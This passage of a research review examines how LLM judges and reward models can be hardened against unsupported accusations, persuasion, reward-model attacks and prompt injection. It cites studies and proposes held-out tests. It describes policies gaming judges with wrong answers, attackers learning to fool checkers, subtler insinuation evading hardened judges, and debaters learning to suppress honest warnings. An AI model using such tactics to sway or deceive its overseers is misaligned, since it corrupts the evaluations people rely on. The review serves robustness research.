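Lim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Reliable to Expressive*, argue that this kind of shortcut is common in safety judges. They think a judge trained on one fixed rubric tends to memorise surface signals, such as polite wording and apologies, without learning to apply the criteria. They trained a 12-billion-parameter judge on about 28,000 examples with a fixed set of rules and 27,000 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for individual cases. The judge saw only the fixed rules in the first two of ten training rounds. The share of individual rubrics then rose by ten percentage points each round, to 80%.

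They tested the judge on 520 answers about financial crime and similar subjects, using three rubrics that differed in style.

| Judge | Accuracy across the three rubrics | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 85.19% to 91.35% | 6.16 points |
| Fixed rules only | 91.72% to 93.16% | 1.44 points |
| Both kinds mixed from the start | 89.24% to 92.84% | 3.60 points |
| Individual rubrics introduced gradually | 94.12% to 94.88% | 0.76 points |

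Gradual training improved average accuracy by 2 points over fixed rules, or about ten answers in the test. The range shrank by 0.68 points, or fewer than four answers. The judge trained only on fixed rules was already steadier than most of the untrained models in the study, so these results do little to support the claim that fixed rules teach surface signals.

A more serious weakness of the test is that the rubrics differed only in wording and emphasis, while the right verdict on each answer stayed the same. A judge that ignored the rubric and relied on its own view of safety would therefore have a range of zero. To test whether a judge follows the rubric, the set would also need a rubric that reverses some of the verdicts, like the lenient policy in Weng and colleagues' study.

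Lim and colleagues found one error close to the reverse of harm framing. A model asked for a script to attack a bank's login system supplied nearly all of it but called it educational. Four untrained judges rated the answer safe, while the trained judge rated it unsafe because the label didn't change what the script could do. This shows that a trained judge can disregard a reassuring label, at least in this case. Lim and colleagues didn't test deliberate attacks, and they didn't report whether the judge trained only on fixed rules also rated the answer safe.

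### New debaters and new questions

A judge trained on today's debates may do worse when the debaters improve. Singh and colleagues tested this with mathematics problems, using pairs of answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. They trained judges on answers from weak models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, then tested them on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on the stronger models' answers in all nine combinations of judge and training method.

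Old training data explains only part of this, because a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. Retraining on the stronger answers is a better test because it keeps the test questions the same, and it raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. One judge based on Llama had lost 4.1 points on the stronger answers and gained back only 0.3 with supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that most of its difficulty wasn't due to old data. The same model gained 7.0 points with DPO, so the training method matters too.

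Singh and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate on new answers to unseen questions than on new answers to questions from training, by 2.1 to 10.2 points in 17 of 18 comparisons. An experimenter who trains on some pool debates and tests on others may therefore overestimate how well the judge will handle parking charges. Test topics should be absent from training.

None of this research involved accusations or framing, and a loss of accuracy isn't the same as a larger verdict shift. But debaters in training will adapt to the judge, so the developer should keep repeating the paired test and retrain the judge if the shift returns. Continuing to train the old judge on new answers may be enough. In Singh and colleagues' DPO experiments, this reduced the loss of accuracy on stronger answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. A fixed set of pairs still can't include every accusation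 a debater might invent, so it may also be worth searching for new attacks during training.

### What a trained judge inherits

Consistency training preserves the original judge's views on plain debates. If safety training has made that judge reluctant to close any pool, it will favour B even when nobody says "dangerous", and the new judge will learn to do the same in both versions. The verdict shift could then be zero while A still had little chance of winning. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can make a model consistently unsafe if it behaves badly on the plain prompts, and they filtered their jailbreak data to avoid this. A developer can't filter out bad verdicts on a moral question so easily.

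Consistency training may make some faults worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied consistency methods to models they had deliberately given various faults. The training reduced some of these, such as exploiting flaws in a reward, but increased sycophancy. They recommend dealing with sycophancy first and testing the model again afterwards. It is unclear whether faults that arise in ordinary training would respond the same way. Before training a judge to be consistent, it would still be sensible to check whether it simply agrees with the most forceful speaker.

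The original weakness can also survive training in a milder form. Gupta and colleagues identified a few components that carry a hint's influence to the model's answer. After consistency training, resetting these components to their state without the hint corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random components corrected at most 12%. The training had apparently weakened the influence of hints without removing the route by which they worked. Further training on harmless instructions made all the models, including the originals, more susceptible to hints, so a developer who updates a judge for another purpose should retest it.

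The model that labels the training data is another source of bias. In the financial study, GPT-4.1 wrote the individual rubrics, and Lim and colleagues warn that it may have passed on its biases. Zangooei and colleagues used five language models to judge whether answers sounded machine-written, so a high score on that criterion means agreement with those models, even if they were wrong. The trained model can also become less capable. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its general knowledge score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

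For harm framing, a simple way to limit the labeller's influence is to show it only the plain version and copy its verdict to the accusing one. The labeller then can't be swayed by the accusation, although its opinion of the pool will still affect the label. This doesn't work for supported harm arguments, because the labeller has to read them. People should label at least some of those examples, and a different group of people should check the finished judge. Phan and colleagues took a simpler precaution by training with scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro and testing with GPT-5.5, since models differ in how much imbalance they count as bias. But if both models give too much weight to the word "dangerous", the test won't reveal the mistake.

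## Does adversarial training prepare a judge for accusations it has not seen?

Adversarial training has made judges and reward models harder to fool with the kinds of attack used in training, but it has often done little against other kinds. None of the studies below trained a judge on harm framing in debates. The closest used arguments about whether a video was a scam.

### How the training loop works

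Instead of relying on a fixed set of pairs, adversarial training keeps searching for new accusations. For the pool judge it would go like this:

1. An attacking model writes accusations for debater B to add to a finished debate. It earns a reward when one moves the verdict towards B without adding evidence.
2. A checker throws out accusations that do add evidence.
3. The remaining successes become training pairs, labelled with the right verdict on the plain debate.
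4. The developer trains the judge on these pairs, mixed with ordinary debates and supported harm arguments.
5. The attacking model searches again, this time against the updated judge.

The developer is looking for the judge *J* that achieves

min over *J* of the average over debates *d* of [ max over allowed accusations *a* of loss(*J*(*d* + *a*), *v*(*d*)) ]

Here *d* is the plain debate, *d* + *a* is the debate with the accusation added, *v*(*d*) is the right verdict on *d*, and the loss is −ln(probability the judge gives to the right side). If the question has no known answer, *v*(*d*) can be the original judge's verdict on *d*, as in consistency training.

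Suppose A should win and B has three allowed accusations. One judge gives A 70%, 65% and 40% after reading them, and another gives A 60%, 58% and 55%. The first judge gives A a slightly higher probability on average, but its worst loss is 0.92 (−ln 0.40) and the second judge's is 0.60 (−ln 0.55), so the second judge scores better on the objective. Using the worst loss makes sense if B is in training, because B will learn to use whichever accusation works best.

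The search can't try every possible sentence, so it finds only the worst accusation among those it tries. A judge that withstands the accusations found by a short search may still fail against one found by a longer search.

### What counts as an allowed accusation?

The search for accusations that change the verdict can also turn up good reasons, so it matters which accusations are allowed. Suppose 5% of the attacking model's accusations contain a real reason to keep the pool open, and these succeed 60% of the time, while empty accusations succeed 10% of the time. Of every 1,000 accusations, 30 succeed with a real reason and 95 without one, so 24% of the successes are due to good reasons rather than harm framing. Training on these accusations would teach the judge to disregard good reasons. A checker that catches 80% of them would reduce their share of the successes to about 6%.

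The attacking model may also learn to fool the checker, since it is rewarded only for accusations that pass, so people should inspect a sample of the accusations that pass in every round. A fixed list of forbidden words would be easier to enforce, but the judge might then learn only the list.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a second reward model as the checker. They rewarded an attacking model for answers that the target scored highly and the second model scored low. Human raters confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models, so the check worked fairly well. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any bad answer that both models score highly.

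In the pool example, the search could target a safety-trained judge and use a helpful-only judge as the checker. It would then find accusations that sway only the safety-trained judge. The search would miss "dangerous" if the word swayed both judges, and it would wrongly flag the swimming figures as an attack if the helpful-only judge neglected real harm.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

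Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as examples of bad answers, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the search for attacks. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues ran the same kind of search for attacks after each round of training, so its eventual failure is weak evidence about other kinds of attack. A chatbot trained on the hardened model's scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, which is better evidence because nobody had designed the chatbot as an attacker. Adding many more attacks made results worse, and they suspect this was because the attacks were too alike.

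Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. They edited bad answers until a reward model scored them above good ones. The table gives the share of these attacks that succeeded within 512 steps.

| Training | Crude edits, such as typos | Word swaps guided by the model's internals | Natural-sounding word swaps | Ordinary accuracy |
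|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 63.0% |
| Guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 62.9% |

None of the models trained on natural-sounding swaps, and these still succeeded 97% of the time after combined training. They did become harder to find, needing 83 edits on average instead of 49, and ordinary accuracy fell only slightly. But a debater would use natural wording, so the protection is weakest against the attacks a judge of debates would mainly face.

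Adding an accusation is more like inserting a sentence. Tamber and colleagues also tested this attack on rerankers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a search. An unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score 21.1% of the time. Training on inserted sentences cut this to 0.2%, even when the test sentences hadn't appeared in training. Training on crude edits or guided swaps left it at 22% to 23%. Training therefore protected against new examples of the same kind of attack, but not against a different kind.

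*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Training attackers and defenders together made the defenders steadily better on tests kept out of training. But a defender never has to obey a hidden instruction, whereas a judge must still heed legitimate accusations.

### Judges trained to resist persuasion

Even familiar tactics can be hard to train a model to resist. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) collected conversations in which persuasion had made a model abandon a right answer, then trained each of six models on 400 of them. After training, GPT-4o-mini kept its right answer 98.6% of the time, up from 60.1%, and Mistral 7B rose from 35.7% to 79.3%. Llama 3.3 70B barely changed (13.1% to 13.7%), and adding a line to its prompt worked better. They trained GPT-4o-mini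 through OpenAI's service and the others with a method that updates only a small set of added weights, which may explain part of the difference.

The test didn't include any tactics that were held out of training. The persuader also always argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored perfectly.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did measure whether a trained judge still noticed harm. In its debates, a prosecutor argues that a video is a scam and a defender argues that it isn't. Both quote the video, and a program checks that the quotations are real. GPT-5.5 wrote misleading arguments from genuine evidence, and the researchers trained debaters on the arguments that best fooled an untrained model. They then trained judges on debates by GPT-5.5 and by the trained debaters. This is closer to one round of adversarial training than to a repeated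 search.

| Judge | Misled by one side alone | Misled when both sides argue | Harmless videos called scams | Scams caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, untrained | 8.5% | 4.1% | 21.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on videos | 12.9% | 3.3% | 4.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on debates | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 85.3% |
| GLM-4.1V, untrained | 57.6% | 10.5% | 11.4% | 74.1% |
| GLM-4.1V, trained on videos | 12.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 85.8% |
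| GLM-4.1V, trained on debates | 4.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 89.9% |

The "misled" columns give the share of initially correct verdicts that a misleading argument overturned. About two-thirds of the test videos were harmless, and for those the misleading argument was a false accusation. Training on videos alone made Qwen more accurate but easier to mislead.

The effect on detecting real harm was mixed. Compared with training on videos alone, training on debates made Qwen miss about nine more of the 436 scams and GLM catch about 18 more. These results are encouraging, but GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading arguments for both training and testing, and nobody searched for new arguments that would fool the trained judges. The prosecutor also cited evidence, so its false charges were more like weak arguments for harm than accusations without evidence.

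### Using an opponent instead of a hardened judge

The debate training by Kenton and colleagues instead leaves the judge unchanged and adds an opponent, Bob, who is supposed to expose the errors in Alice's mathematics.

The model playing both parts was of about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The researchers used the correct answers only to count its errors, which they summarised with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

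MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right answers the judge accepted and rejected, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong answers it accepted and rejected. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose Alice is right on 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 65 of her right answers and 20 of her 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.34 because it accepts most of the wrong answers.

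Without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training while Alice's reward rose, so Alice was winning votes with wrong answers. The MCC stayed stable for much longer with Bob. Kenton and colleagues plot these trends but don't give one figure for the reduction in judge errors. They report that Bob closed 45% of the gap in Alice's peak accuracy between training on the judge's votes (72.6%) and training on the correct answers (77.3%). The 45% is rough because the 77.3% comes from a single training run.

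Slower learning may explain some of the stability. With Bob present, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. But Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, so slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

Bob also needed training, since an untrained critic did no better than having no critic in early experiments. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, letting Alice answer Bob recovered much of the lost accuracy.

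None of this made the judge harder to fool. In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues describe Bob using capitals and insisting that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". A dispute about mathematics is unlikely to get much closer to harm framing. Bob became just as adversarial when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, so training might also override an instruction not to make accusations.

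After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob, so Bob's behaviour matters less for their purpose than for the council's. The council can't discard either debater, because it wants a fair verdict between them.

### Would an opponent help with moral questions?

The judge can check a calculation step that Bob says is wrong, but an accusation such as "This is a dangerous position" contains no step to check. A can reply that B has offered no evidence, though that reply still has to persuade the judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob using correct answers, and Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Similarly, A may correctly identify an accusation as unsupported and still lose the debate because it fails to convince the judge.

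We also can't calculate an MCC for whether the pool should close, because there is no answer key to show who was fooled. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge in place of the key, but that judge might have the same weakness.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found such shared weaknesses in school mathematics. Zhou trained a small Qwen model on its own verdicts about its answers, and limited its reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. A larger Qwen judge that took no part in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Even a panel that required agreement between judges from three developers accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs.

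When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Before reading the speeches, the judge in the pool debate could likewise work out from the accounts whether the earlier closure saved money. But its early answer on whether the pool should close would only be its own opinion, and judging the debaters against it would defeat the purpose of a debate.

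The experimenter can still run paired tests during training by pausing at intervals, adding the same accusations to saved debates, and measuring how much the verdicts shift. A growing shift would show that the judge is becoming easier to sway. If the judge is fixed, the experimenter can instead add new accusations from the latest debates to see whether debater B has found more effective ones.

### How hardening can go wrong

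If the judge stops responding to "dangerous", B may turn to insinuation, such as "I wonder who will be watching the river next summer." This makes no claim that A can refute, and a checker may not recognise it as an accusation. Two results suggest that accusations could become subtler in this way, though no study here tracked it. Natural-sounding swaps still worked after Tamber and colleagues' training, and in Zhou's results, the wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter and cleanly laid out, with the mistakes hidden in the arithmetic.

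The judge may also learn to discount particular phrases without recognizing the tactic behind them. It might ignore "dangerous" but be swayed by "this would put families at risk". *HARVE* (2026), which studied 13 ways of exploiting reward models, reports that isolated surface cues don't capture the problem well. It finds internal patterns that distinguish good answers from exploitative ones and edits the reward model to respond less to those patterns. This reportedly worked better than further training. For harm framing, the same internal patterns may also respond to real harm, in which case the edit would weaken the judge's response to both.

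A judge trained against many false accusations may start to penalise anyone who mentions harm. This isn't inevitable, since the two scam judges moved in opposite directions. *BARRED* (2026) gives a small example of similar overgeneralisation. A model labelled a text as health advice merely because it contained health information, then changed its label after reading other models' arguments. Irpan and colleagues' training against jailbreaks had a similar side effect on harmless requests.

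If a judge has learned to punish talk of harm, B could exploit it by baiting A into an honest warning. Suppose engineers have found that the pool's roof is unsafe. B asks why the pool can't stay open for one more winter, and A truthfully answers that the roof could collapse. A then loses votes for giving the best reason to close the pool. A debater trained with this judge would learn not to mention the roof, and the council would never hear about it. There seems to be no direct evidence of baiting, but it is easy to test for. The experimenter can write one version in which A gives the documented warning and another in which A gives an evasive answer of the same length, then check that A does better with the warning.

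### A test with unfamiliar accusations

Accusations in new debates may still resemble those in training, so testing on new debates isn't enough. The experimenter should hold out three things separately, then all three together.

| Held out | Used in training | Used only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Type of accusation | Bare labels and unsupported predictions | Attacks on character and insinuations |
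| Topic | The pool and the library | Parking charges and housing |
| Attacking model | Models from two developers | A model from a third developer |
| All three | As above | A new model attacking character or insinuating harm in debates about parking or housing |

Changing one thing at a time shows where protection fails, and changing everything shows what to expect in use. The original judge should take the same tests, since some accusations may never have been effective. Then:

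share of the gain that carries over = fall in verdict shift on held-out accusations / fall in verdict shift on familiar ones

If training cuts the shift from 10 points to 2 on familiar accusations and from 8 to 6 on unfamiliar ones, only a quarter of the reduction carries over. The experimenter should then swap the training and testing types, in case insinuations are harder to resist than labels.

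If each test uses 400 unrelated debates and the flip rate is 20%, the interval around a small verdict shift extends about 4.4 points either side. The four held-out tests and the one with familiar accusations would need 2,000 debates in total. To measure harm sensitivity, each test also needs its own supported harm arguments, including some honest warnings that the other side has provoked.

The experimenter should let the new attacking model practise against the finished judge. In *GPT-Red*, attackers trained against a fixed defender worked mainly on that defender. Accusations designed for an older judge may therefore fail against the new one because they target the older judge's weaknesses, not because the new judge is robust. The attacker also needs enough practice, since Tamber and colleagues found that short searches made their models look much safer than they were. The experimenter should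 use separate debates for the practice and the final measurement, and shouldn't train the judge on either. Once the developer has used the results to improve the judge, those accusations are no longer unfamiliar and the next test needs new ones.
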